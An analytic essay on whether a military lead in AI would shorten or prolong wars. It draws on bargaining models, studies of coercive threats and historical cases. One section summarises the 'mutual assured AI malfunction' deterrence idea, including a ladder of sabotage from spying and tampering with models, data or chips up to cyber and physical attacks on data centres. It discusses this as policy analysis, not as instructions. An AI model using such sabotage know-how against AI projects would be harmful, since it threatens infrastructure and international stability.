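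China faced a similar choice in Korea in 1950, a case that *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) uses to explain why strong states hide their strength. In late November, American commanders thought that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced over 440,000 United Nations troops. China had in fact moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, hiding them by day. Deploying them openly might have persuaded the Americans to stop short of the Chinese border, but it would also have exposed them to air attack.

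In Slantchev's model, a strong side sometimes makes the modest demand that a weak one would make. It accepts worse terms if the other side agrees, but fights an unprepared enemy if the other side refuses. So although the weaker side in the table is right to lower its estimate when the leader stays silent, it shouldn't conclude that the leader has nothing. Surprisingly, the more a defender would gain by preparing, the less often the strong side feigns weakness, because such a defender prepares as a precaution and is harder to fool.

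A leader may be able to escape the dilemma by giving up some of its capability. Reich (2022), in *Signaling Strength with Handicaps*, argues that strong states can prove their strength by deliberately making themselves less effective in combat, because they fight better with a handicap than weak ones do. Revealing a cyber tool could work this way. A leader whose AI can find another flaw next week loses little by revealing one tool, whereas a bluffer would give up the only one it has. If so, a broad lead should be easier to prove than a single secret weapon.

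### AI advice and overconfidence

The leader's own estimate of 0.9 may also be wrong. Holmes notes that a weapon kept completely secret may underperform, or not work at all, because nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions.

Officials already judge such risks poorly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who estimated the chance that various statements about world affairs were true. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. That 32-point error is about twice the disagreement over the odds that the worked example can absorb. The officials were especially prone to believe false statements, a tendency the study links to wars in which both sides overestimate their chances. The judgments were quick survey answers,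 not war plans. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

AI advice could make the problem worse by making people less willing to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people hard questions about details in films and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions on which the AI's advice would be wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 but lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones made people consult the AI somewhat less, but those with access still declined far less often than those without.

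Answering film trivia is very different from making decisions in a war cabinet, and real advisers would not use a system that was nearly always wrong. But people may be overconfident even when the AI's advice is good. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised people's scores by about three points, but they overestimated their performance by about four points.

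Future officers did better in an experiment closer to military work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Counting only the rounds where the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets were more willing to switch when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested.

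Military training may explain the difference, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it, and the public took the test three years earlier. An aircraft identification is also easier to check than a forecast of who will win a war, because a cadet can look again at the shape of the tail.

In a crisis, each government's AI would work from that government's own secrets and assumptions. Staff who would once have told a minister they didn't know who would win might now report a 70% chance of victory, and the other side's staff might do the same. Neither government could show the other the basis for its figure without revealing its plans. But accurate AI forecasts could correct officials who are as badly calibrated as those in the NATO survey, if leaders are willing to accept unwelcome forecasts, including forecasts of defeat.

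### When a lead informs the weaker side

An AI lead is most likely to shorten a war when the weaker side can see it working and cannot do much about it. Drones that destroy a defender's vehicles every day for a month provide this kind of evidence, if the defender cannot jam them effectively. The leading side must also expect the war to do it serious harm, since otherwise it may prefer fighting to revealing what its AI can do. The defender's generals must also report their losses honestly.

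An AI lead is more likely to prolong a war when it depends on a few secrets that the rival could quickly counter. The weaker side then starts the war too optimistic, and may stay that way if its own advisers, human or artificial, keep producing confident forecasts. Cyber capabilities fit this description best. The stronger side has much less reason to hide them once it has used them, so the weaker side may learn more about them in the first week of fighting than in years of peace. But the weaker side also learns which flaws to repair, and once it has repaired them, it has some reason to think that the worst is over and to fight on.

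## Why might the weaker side refuse terms or strike first?

A growing AI lead can create a commitment problem, because both governments expect the odds in a war to change. The weaker side may then reject terms that look generous, or prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

### A promise the leader would not keep

To see why large, rapid shifts in power are so dangerous in Powell's analysis, suppose that two states dispute something worth 100 today and another 200 over the years to come. One of them leads in AI, but its armed forces do not yet benefit, so a war now would have even odds. The winner would take everything, present and future, and the fighting would cost each side 20. If the weaker side waits until the lead has matured, its chance of winning falls to 10%. War is therefore worth:

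- 0.5 × 300 − 20 = 130 to the weaker side if it fights now
- 0.1 × 200 − 20 = 0 to the weaker side if it fights later

Once the weaker side can gain nothing from war, the leader no longer has to concede anything. The weaker side can therefore count only on what it gets today. Even if the leader gives up all of today's 100, that is less than the 130 the weaker side would get by attacking, so it attacks.

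War now is worth 130 to each side, so both would prefer any deal that gave the weaker side between 130 and 170 of the full 300. But the weaker side would have to receive at least 30 of its share later, and the leader could then refuse to hand it over.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons why a country that leads in AI would find it hard to make a promise of restraint believable. First, a penalty that looks large now, such as a damaged reputation, may be trivial compared with what the country could gain by breaking its promise later, so an aggressive government would make the same promise as a restrained one and wait. Second, the government's aims may change, or a different government may take office.

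Some changes to the example would remove the motive for war:

| Change to the example | War now is worth | Most the weaker side can count on without war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 100 |
| Its later chance of winning falls only to 40% | 130 | 160 |
| It thinks the lead has only an even chance of maturing | 130 | 140 |
| War costs each side 60 instead of 20 | 90 | 100 |

The weaker side loses this motive if its later odds of winning stay at 25% or better, if it thinks the lead has at most a 62.5% chance of maturing, or if war costs each side 50 or more.

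Uncertainty may therefore do a lot to keep the peace. Patell and Guest note that a rival might doubt that AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. If a government thought the first claim was 80% likely, and each later claim was 80% likely given the ones before it, it would put the chance of all three at about 51%, which isn't enough to make it attack in the example.

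The example also assumes that the leader will later take everything it can. Powell's test for when war is certain is stricter, because it assumes the weaker side will get the best terms the leader would accept without fighting. A later war would be worth 0.9 × 200 − 20 = 160 to the leader, so it might leave the other 40 to its rival. The weaker side would then get 140 in total and keep the peace. But if AI cuts the cost of war to 10 for each side, war now is worth 140 to the weaker side and the most it could get peacefully falls to 130, so it attacks even if the leader would have offered its best terms.

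The speed of the weaker side's decline matters as well as its size. If its odds of winning fell by a percentage point or two a year, the leader could persuade it not to fight by making a small concession each year, but a sudden collapse leaves no time for that.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Instead of starting a war, a state could attack the rival AI project it fears. In the example, sabotage that kept the odds even would make the future worth 80 to the weaker side instead of nothing. If the leader did not retaliate, a campaign with a one in four chance of success would be worth trying as long as the weaker side lost less than 20 by carrying it out. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND makes a similar point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that some ways of attacking AI need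 very little investment, and that a state has little reason to forgo such an attack just because it will probably fail.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scheme of deterrence based on such attacks. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built and controlled it could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would disable the project before it was finished. A state that expected this would have little reason to start one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

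A rival could climb a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

1. Spy on the developers to learn what they are building.
2. Secretly tamper with the model, its training data or its chips, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Openly attack the data centres' cooling or power supply by cyber means.
4. Destroy data centres or power plants by force.
5. Threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

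Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. The results of training a model are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, so sabotage is hard to detect. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

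*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading powers and needs no treaty, but that governments have to maintain it. It recommends that they make clear which steps they are ready to take, put large data centres far from cities and improve their ability to sabotage AI projects through cyberattacks. It also recommends allowing inspections, so that a rival doesn't attack a data centre that only runs consumer services.

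Sabotage that the victim mistakes for a software bug avoids retaliation, but it also gives the victim no reason to stop its AI project. To deter a rival, a state must let it know that it can and will attack, and the rival can then look for the weakness and repair it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and that would be unstable. It also predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress rather than stop it for good.

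It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. An AI project grows gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a distinct event, so the project's owner can add computing power in steps too small to provoke a response. Delaney gives this objection some weight in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* but thinks vague limits can also deter. For example, Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusions into NATO airspace would lead a member country to shoot down its aircraft, and it would probably intrude more if it knew its aircraft were safe.

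The two sides are also unequally vulnerable. Mueller observes that a state losing the AI race might gladly let both sides' AI sectors suffer, because the leader would lose more. To deter such a state, the leader would have to threaten something more valuable than the rival's data centres, which raises the risk of a wider war.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the case for MAIM into three claims, with the United States as leader and China as rival:

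| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its proponents expect. The same figures give about a 17% chance that the Chinese attacks succeed and the United States refuses to back down. The figures are rough personal judgements, but a scheme that fails dangerously about twice for every three times it works would be a poor basis for peace. Mutual assured destruction is less fragile because neither side can gain by carrying out a limited version of the threat every few months.

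### How likely is a preventive war?

Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at one extreme of the debate on preventive conflict and RAND's Zachary Burdette and co-authors at the other. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low. The two positions are closer than they appear because Hendrycks and colleagues mostly expect sabotage, which a state might risk even if it would never risk war.

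According to the newsletter Import AI, which quotes a version of the study titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the risk of a preventive attack depends on four things: how much power is expected to shift, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three closely match parts of the worked example.

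The RAND analysts also found that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to stop a rival from getting one. In Powell's mechanism, the side with a motive to attack is the one that is strong for now but expects to decline. A monopolist whose rival is catching up is in that position, even though the state without AGI has more to fear.

Reversing the numbers in the example shows this. Suppose the leader would win with probability 0.9 today, but its rival will catch up and make the odds even. War now is worth 0.9 × 300 − 20 = 250 to the leader. If it waits, it can get at most 220, which is all of today's 100 plus 120 of the future's 200, because its rival could by then gain 80 by fighting. The leader attacks even if it expects the best possible terms later, whereas the weaker side in the original example attacked only because it expected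 harsh terms.

The costs in the example are far too low for a war between nuclear powers. This leader would stop wanting to attack if war cost each side 35, and losing several cities would be worse for it than losing everything in dispute. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to remove a country's vulnerability to nuclear attack. A state with AGI therefore couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, and its rivals would have less reason to panic about it developing AGI first. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* likewise argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, partly because of American nuclear deterrence.

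The early nuclear age supports the view that preventive war is unlikely. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, although both countries were far weaker then than they later became. States have attacked less formidable opponents, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. An AI leader would therefore be more likely to attack a country with no nuclear weapons and few powerful allies.

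In his chapter, Mueller argues that expectations about AGI will affect stability more than the actual rate of progress. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies a contradiction in the case for racing. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a race gives the rival a strong reason to go to war. An American politician who tells voters that whoever gets superintelligence first will rule the world also gives Beijing a reason to stop the US from getting it first.

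Mueller suggests that China's leaders might instead let the Americans develop advanced AI first, copy the results and expect to put them to better use. Espionage would then be much more valuable than sabotage, because China could not steal a model from a data centre it had destroyed. Weisiger expects only limited gains from being first to use AGI in war, and thinks preventive conflict is unlikely if leaders agree.

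Fearon thinks a first strike is less likely to be premeditated than to grow out of a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike. Powell shows that such a crisis resembles a preventive war, because a state that waits gives its opponent the chance to move first. If fighting destroys a tenth of what the two sides are disputing, no division of it is safe once a side's chance of winning is more than about 11 percentage points higher if it attacks first than if it is attacked. AI-assisted cyberattacks on command systems could create such an advantage. Fearon notes that they could also have the opposite effect if both governments suspected hidden flaws in their own systems and lost confidence in any complicated attack.

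### Why the loser fears disarming

A war can also continue for similar reasons. Peace terms often require the loser to give up territory or weapons that it would need to resist later demands. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over land that also gives its owner a military advantage. The states avoid war if each small concession shifts the military balance only a little, although one of them may keep losing land. They may fight if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts the balance suddenly.

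In Powell's more realistic version, the sudden shift in power has to be fairly large to make war certain. If fighting destroys a tenth of the prize, the shift must again be about 11 percentage points. Powell thought that few rivers or ridges would shift power that much. Handing over a whole category of weapons could easily do so.

Libya gives governments under pressure to disarm a recent reason to worry. In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, Libya's ruler Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up the country's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Western governments lifted sanctions and restored relations. In March 2011, after Gaddafi's forces moved to crush an uprising, the United States, Britain, France and others began an air campaign under a United Nations mandate to protect civilians. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October. Within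 days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry described the 2003 agreement as a trick to disarm Libya before invading it.

That reading is exaggerated. Libya was still far from having a nuclear weapon in 2003, so it gave up the prospect of a deterrent rather than a working one. For several years afterward, it received what it had been promised. The uprising began before the intervention, and there is no good evidence that Washington or London was planning in 2003 to overthrow Gaddafi later.

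But the case would worry a cautious government even if everyone had acted in good faith. By 2011 George W. Bush and Tony Blair had left office, and Barack Obama and David Cameron faced a crisis that Bush and Blair hadn't foreseen. This is Patell and Guest's problem of changing aims, and it means that even a sincere promise from Bush and Blair would not have protected Gaddafi.

A state that lost a war to a rival with superior AI might have to surrender chips, data centres and military models. It would then depend on the winner's restraint while the winner's systems kept improving. The loser's negotiators could accept that the war was lost and still prefer to keep fighting for terms that left them some means of resistance.

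### Why the winner may want total defeat

The winner also fears that the loser will recover and try again. Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) uses this fear to explain why some wars are much longer and more destructive than others. Wars that begin because one side fears decline are harder to stop than wars that begin from optimism, because battles do not remove the cause of the fear.

Weisiger argues that such wars also change what the victim wants. A declining state that attacks out of fear makes large demands because it is trying to secure its position permanently. The victim may not see this fear and may conclude that the attacker is aggressive by nature and will break any agreement. It then wants to destroy the attacking government, even if a limited peace would do the victim much less harm than fighting on.

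One of the book's main cases is Paraguay's war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870. In Weisiger's account, Paraguay's ruler, Francisco Solano López, went to war because he feared that his larger neighbours were becoming too strong. The allies agreed by treaty in 1865 to fight until they had overthrown his government, and planned to demolish Paraguay's main river fortress and strip the country of arms. López sought terms in 1866, but the allies insisted on his removal. The war lasted until Brazilian troops killed him in 1870. By then, a large part of Paraguay's population had died.

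The same thing could happen after an attack on AI infrastructure. A government that bombed a rival's data centres because it feared falling permanently behind would see the attack as defensive. The rival might conclude that it could never safely develop AI while that government was in power, and respond to a limited strike by demanding regime change.

Explaining why such wars start is easier than explaining how they stop short of total defeat. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that earlier accounts of the commitment problem do not show how fighting solves it. They argue that destruction can eventually make peace possible because it leaves less to gain from continued fighting or a surprise attack. If so, a winning side that avoids most losses because of its AI may take longer to reach that point.

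A winner can also pursue an opponent's total defeat only if that opponent cannot retaliate too severely. Demanding the overthrow of a nuclear-armed government would risk the destruction the winner was trying to prevent. Wars between nuclear powers are therefore more likely to stop with both fears unresolved.

### Which of these fears AI makes worse

AI strengthens the fear of decline mainly by making a rapid shift in power more plausible. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times the pace of a person. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. A rival would have little time to negotiate before the balance of power changed.

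Most kinds of military power would change more slowly than AI models, since armed forces still have to obtain new equipment and learn to use it. These delays give the leader time to offer concessions and the rival time to build defences. A sudden shift is most plausible in cyber capabilities, which depend much less on factories.

If rivals can copy the best AI models within months, the loser has less reason to fear permanent inferiority, but the winner has more reason to fear that its victory will be temporary. A lasting lead would have the opposite effect. In either case, the two sides could not easily agree on terms.

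AI also makes it harder to check that a defeated rival has disarmed. The rival's engineers keep their knowledge, and a copy of a model is far easier to hide than a missile factory. Large numbers of advanced chips are harder to hide than a model. Miles Brundage notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the supply of these chips is concentrated and each can do only a limited amount of computing, so inspectors could in principle account for most of the computing power. A winner that trusted their count would have less reason to insist on occupying the country.

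## How often do threats by much stronger states work?

A state that doesn't want to occupy its rival has to get its way through threats or limited force. Studies have found that such attempts work between about 40% and a little over 50% of the time, depending on what counts as success. Much greater military strength does not clearly improve the odds.

### What the counts show

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material, such as who held a piece of land, and threatened force if it refused. It includes bluffs, because the target often cannot recognise a bluff at the time. It excludes threats between states already at war. It also excludes demands to accept something the challenger has already seized, because the target can comply by doing nothing.

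In this count, a threat succeeds if the target voluntarily meets the main substance of every demand. That happened in 87 cases, or 41.4%. The American demand that Iraq leave Kuwait in 1990 counts as a failure, even though an American-led coalition later drove the Iraqis out. Comparable studies of deterrence report success rates of 50% to 59%. That fits Schelling's view that compellence is harder than deterrence, though states make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

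Challengers with larger military budgets than their targets succeeded in 59 of 163 cases (36%), while those with equal or smaller budgets succeeded in 28 of 47 (60%). Threats backed by mobilisation or conspicuous manoeuvres worked half the time, compared with one time in eight for other threats.

*On Death Ground* (Haun 2010) covers only great powers confronting states too weak to threaten their survival, and includes cases where the great power was already using force. The success rate for its 77 cases ranges from 43% to 71%, depending on how much fighting the definition of success allows. Haun's later book, *Coercion, Survival, and War*, covers American crises with weak states from 1950 to 2011.

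| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser | 210 threats between states of any size | Target complies in full | 41% |
| Haun | 77 great-power demands on weak states | Target complies after threats or a token use of force | 43% |
| Haun | The same 77 | Target complies after at most limited force | 56% |
| Haun | The same 77 | Great power achieves its core aims, by full-scale war if necessary | 71% |
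| Haun | 19 American attempts using threats alone | Target complies | 32% |

Great powers usually got what they wanted from weak states in the end, but often only after fighting for it.

### The threats nobody had to make

Strength may help a state get its way even if its threats rarely succeed. A weaker government may give way as soon as a powerful neighbour raises a matter, before the neighbour makes a threat that would be counted in the data. The hypothetical figures below show how much this could distort the comparison.

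| | Strong state | Weak state |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 100 | 100 |
| Rival gives way before any threat | 60 | 5 |
| Threats made | 40 | 10 |
| Threats that work | 15 | 6 |
| Success rate a researcher would record | 37.5% | 60% |
| Disputes won without war | 75 | 11 |

The recorded rates resemble Sechser's, but the strong state wins nearly seven times as many disputes. Strong states may also demand more. A post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90% of what is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and both succeed half the time. The strong states therefore gain three times as much.

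Sechser's data include some quick capitulations that the standard crisis datasets miss, but they cannot include threats that were never made. Haun's data have the opposite gap, because they leave out disputes in which a great power gave way to avoid a crisis.

The missing cases matter more for a peaceful rivalry than for ending a war. In a peaceful rivalry, the state that leads in AI might win many concessions without issuing an ultimatum, whereas a government that is already fighting has refused to yield quietly.

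### Larger demands and the fear of more

Strong states' threats may also fail more often because states that lose less by fighting have more reason to risk a large demand. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models a state that doesn't know how much its target minds fighting, like the stronger side in the earlier example, which had to choose between a safe demand of 92 and a risky demand of 100. With the costs of fighting from that example, and if the state is equally likely to start with any belief about its opponent, the model implies that 14% of its threats fail. If AI cuts the state's cost of fighting from 5 to 1, the failure rate rises to 26%, although the state still does better on average by taking the risk.

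The target also has to think about the next dispute. Suppose there is an even chance of a second one of the same size. A soft target, which values the damage from fighting at 10, would give up all 100 if this were the only dispute. But accepting would reveal that it is soft, and its opponent would then demand 100 next time instead of 92. At even odds, that extra 8 is an expected loss of 4, so the target now refuses any first demand above 96.

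In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that strong challengers tend to underestimate how much giving in would damage the target's reputation, so they compensate the target too little. A challenger that understood this could ask for less or offer something in return.

Sechser's main example is the Soviet Union's threat against Finland in 1939, which failed even though the Soviet Union was strong enough to win the war that followed. Stalin wanted a naval base, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border farther from Leningrad. Soviet negotiators asked about individual islands to find out how much the Finns would concede, but Finland refused the demands, and the Soviet Union invaded in November. Perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died before Finland ceded even more land than Stalin had first demanded.

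A state can sometimes give in to a threat without inviting more demands. Treisman (2004) points out in *Rational Appeasement* that a state with several potential enemies may appease one to save its resources for deterring the others. Observers who understand this won't take the concession as a sign of weakness. This reasoning applies less to a state whose main worry is a single rival with a growing AI lead.

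Haun thinks weak states resist mainly when the present demand would endanger the state, its government or its leader. Haun doubts that fear of later demands explains most refusals, because great powers have often eased that fear by bringing in other powers or by carrying out agreements in small steps. The survival explanation correctly predicted 66% of the 77 outcomes, while the explanation based on later demands correctly predicted 43% of the 67 to which Haun applied it.

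The comparison is less decisive than it appears, because predicting success every time would have been right in 56% of the cases. Haun also assumed that a state fears further demands when a great power has already deployed enough troops to enforce them. Such a deployment also makes the first threat more believable, so the test mixes two opposite effects. For a state told to hand over its weapons, the explanations are largely the same, because later demands would threaten its survival.

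Some threats fail because the state making them wants them to fail. In February 1991, just before the ground war over Kuwait, Saddam Hussein accepted a Soviet plan that gave Iraq 21 days to withdraw. President George H. W. Bush instead demanded withdrawal within 48 hours, which would have meant abandoning heavy weapons. According to Haun, the administration feared that Iraq would comply and its best divisions would survive. Such cases lower the success rate of threats, but they are weak evidence of limits on what strong states can achieve by threatening.

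### The dispute over nuclear superiority

Nuclear weapons provide the largest body of evidence on whether an overwhelming technological advantage helps a state make threats. In Sechser's data, nuclear-armed states succeeded in only 6 of 33 threats (18%) against states without nuclear weapons, compared with 46% for all other threats. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) found that nuclear-armed challengers were no more likely to succeed than other challengers, even after allowing for possible selection effects. The paper argues that nuclear weapons are a poor means of seizing what is in dispute, and that using them as punishment would have serious consequences for the state that did so.

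Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion after studying 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, finding that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that nuclear-armed states had an advantage over opponents without nuclear weapons. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig criticised the compellence data for implying that military weakness helps a state coerce others, but selection effects could produce that pattern even if the data are accurate. The two groups of researchers also measure different outcomes, since a state can prevail in a crisis by defending what it already has.

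Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, object that most of the cases in both camps' statistics involved no nuclear threat. They find only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, three of which plausibly worked: the American threat to Japan in 1945, threats during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

Three successes are too few for a reliable rate, but Downes and Glaser's explanation is useful. Governments that know about an opponent's arsenal take it into account before deciding to stand firm. Those that remain in the crisis are the determined ones, so the arsenal no longer predicts which of them will back down. This doesn't apply to a surprise weapon, because the target could not have considered it beforehand.

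A well-known AI lead may therefore add little to a threat once a war has begun. A capability that appears during the war could add more, at least until the enemy finds a countermeasure.

### When force is cheap

In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that the United States weakened its own threats by reducing the burden of war on itself. It relied on volunteers instead of conscripts, used contractors and drones, and borrowed money instead of raising taxes. A state that can use force with little sacrifice may threaten it over something it barely cares about, so its target can no longer take a threat as evidence that the state cares enough to fight for long.

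Chamberlain counted 11 American compellent threats during the Cold War and eight afterwards, with success rates of 55% and 25%. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser questions three of the Cold War successes. One is a nuclear warning to China in 1953 that may never have arrived. Another is a 1970 naval deployment credited with turning back Syrian tanks. The deployment was meant to deter Moscow, and the tanks were stopped by breakdowns and Jordanian resistance. If all three cases are counted as failures, the Cold War success rate falls to 27%, almost the same as the later rate.

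Sechser also finds this logic puzzling, because an enemy has no obvious reason to doubt that a state will carry out a threat that demands little of it. In Libya in 2011, Muammar Gaddafi could see that the United States was willing to bomb, and President Obama had publicly ruled out sending ground troops. On Sechser's reading, American signals showed too clearly that Washington was unwilling to occupy Libya. Amy Zegart argues that armed drones can make threats more credible because a state can sustain their use.

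*Flying to Fail* (Post 2019) gives better evidence that signals are weak when they demand little of the sender. It distinguishes air, naval and land mobilisations in 210 cases of compellence, and finds that air mobilisations lowered the chance of success compared with the alternatives. Post attributes this to air mobilisations being less expensive, putting fewer lives at risk and being politically easier, and to their doing little to raise the risk of fighting or shift the balance of power. States may also choose aircraft for disputes they care less about, which would give their targets good reason to take the threat less seriously.

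These findings are compatible if a threat's credibility depends on what the state is threatening to do. Cheap drones make it more believable that a state will continue strikes for another year, but not that it will invade. Using them may suggest that the state is avoiding the casualties an invasion would bring.

### Punishment and denial

The effect of another year of strikes depends on what they hit. Robert Pape, in *Bombing to Win* (1996), distinguishes punishment, which hurts the population until its government gives in, from denial, which wrecks the government's military strategy for winning or holding out, so that it expects to gain nothing from further fighting.

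Pape examined 40 cases of coercion by air power and counted 16 successes. His main conclusion is that denial, or preventing the enemy's military strategy from succeeding, can work, while punishing civilians with conventional bombs almost never wins important concessions. Governments will let their people suffer a great deal for territory or independence, and bombing may turn the population's anger on the attacker.

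The Vietnam War shows how the effect of bombing can depend on the enemy's strategy. In Pape's account, American bombing from 1965 to 1968 could do little against a guerrilla war that needed few supplies. In 1972 North Vietnam launched a conventional offensive with tanks and artillery, which needed a steady flow of fuel and ammunition. Bombing could interrupt that flow, and it helped defeat the offensive.

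But the resulting agreement did not last. North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975, after American forces had left. Denial had made one offensive fail, but it had not convinced Hanoi that every later offensive would fail. Sechser points out that the terms North Vietnam signed after the bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972 were virtually identical to those it had accepted three months earlier.

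Scholars also disagree about how to code such cases. Pape counts a success if the target concedes while it could still resist, even after major battles. His successes therefore include the German invasion of Poland and the Soviet invasion of Finland, both in 1939, and the Korean War. Haun classes all three as brute force. Poland fits Pape's definition especially poorly, because its government went into exile and never surrendered. Such a broad definition makes denial look more effective, because it counts as coercion cases where the enemy gave up after its army was beaten in the field. Pape still has a reason to include such surrenders in the study of how wars end, because a government that stops while it could still fight has chosen to stop.

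NATO's 78-day air campaign over Kosovo in 1999 suggests that bombing also needs a diplomatic way out. In *Bombing to Bargain*, Allen and Vincent (2011) found that mediation, as well as the intensity and duration of the bombing, helped predict the Serbian government's behaviour. The United States also softened its terms during the crisis. Haun notes that it agreed to admit Russian troops to the peacekeeping force under a United Nations mandate, but still insisted that Serbia give up control of Kosovo.

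### What AI adds to a threat

AI should help most with denial. Software that quickly finds fuel trucks, bridges and missile launchers lets an attacker hit them before the enemy can move or repair them, and cheap drones let it keep doing so. An enemy that depends on armoured columns and large depots could soon be unable to carry out its strategy. One that fights in small groups, or needs only an occasional successful attack on shipping, has fewer targets whose loss would matter. An enemy may also change its strategy once it sees what the attacker can find.

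Precision also makes punishment more selective. An attacker could cut the power to a ministry without blacking out a city, or threaten particular officials. Sparing civilians is valuable in itself, but it removes some of the pain that punishment depends on. Threatening the leaders personally works only if they are sure that conceding will make them safer.

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that power makes a state's threats more credible but makes its promises to hold back if the target complies less credible, which is why powerful states need a reputation for restraint. A survey experiment supports the argument, though it asked Americans about a hypothetical dispute with China, and their answers had no real consequences for them.

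When an attacker loses less by using force, it also gives up less by threatening again, so a second round of demands becomes more likely. In the earlier example, if a second dispute becomes certain, the largest first demand the soft target will accept falls from 96 to 92.

A threat by a state with superior AI is therefore most likely to work when it makes a limited demand that the target can meet without becoming defenceless, and when it is backed by strikes that visibly defeat the target's military plan. A demand that the target surrender its AI systems is much less likely to work, because the target would be afraid to disarm.

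## What did earlier technological leads settle?

A threatened government can refuse the stronger side's demands, and the stronger side then has to decide whether to fight. The cases below are six wars and one peacetime monopoly in which one side had a clear lead in an important military technology. A result counts as lasting until the loser overturns it or the winner goes to war again over the same issues. The size given for each lead is a rough judgement.

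| Case | Size of the lead | What the winner demanded | Who could surrender for the loser | Occupation | How long the result lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Opium War, 1839–42 | Very large on water, smaller inland | Trade rights, an indemnity, Hong Kong | The emperor, through envoys | Hong Kong, and two other islands until China had paid | Trade terms 14 years; Hong Kong until 1997 |
| Sudan, 1898 | Very large | The end of the Mahdist state | Its ruler, who never did | Until 1956 | 57 years |
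| Japan, 1945 | Large in industry and air power, total in atomic weapons | Unconditional surrender | The emperor | Until 1952 | Still holds |
| American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | Total, but in one weapon | International control of atomic energy, without an ultimatum | Stalin, who had not lost a war | None | No settlement |
| Iraq, 1991 | Very large | Withdrawal from Kuwait, then disarmament | Saddam Hussein | None beyond a brief presence in the south | Kuwait's border still holds; disarmament terms led to war after 12 years |
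| Afghanistan, 2001 | Very large | Al-Qaeda's leaders, then the Taliban's removal | Taliban leaders, who offered to | Until 2021 | No settlement; the Taliban returned after 20 years |
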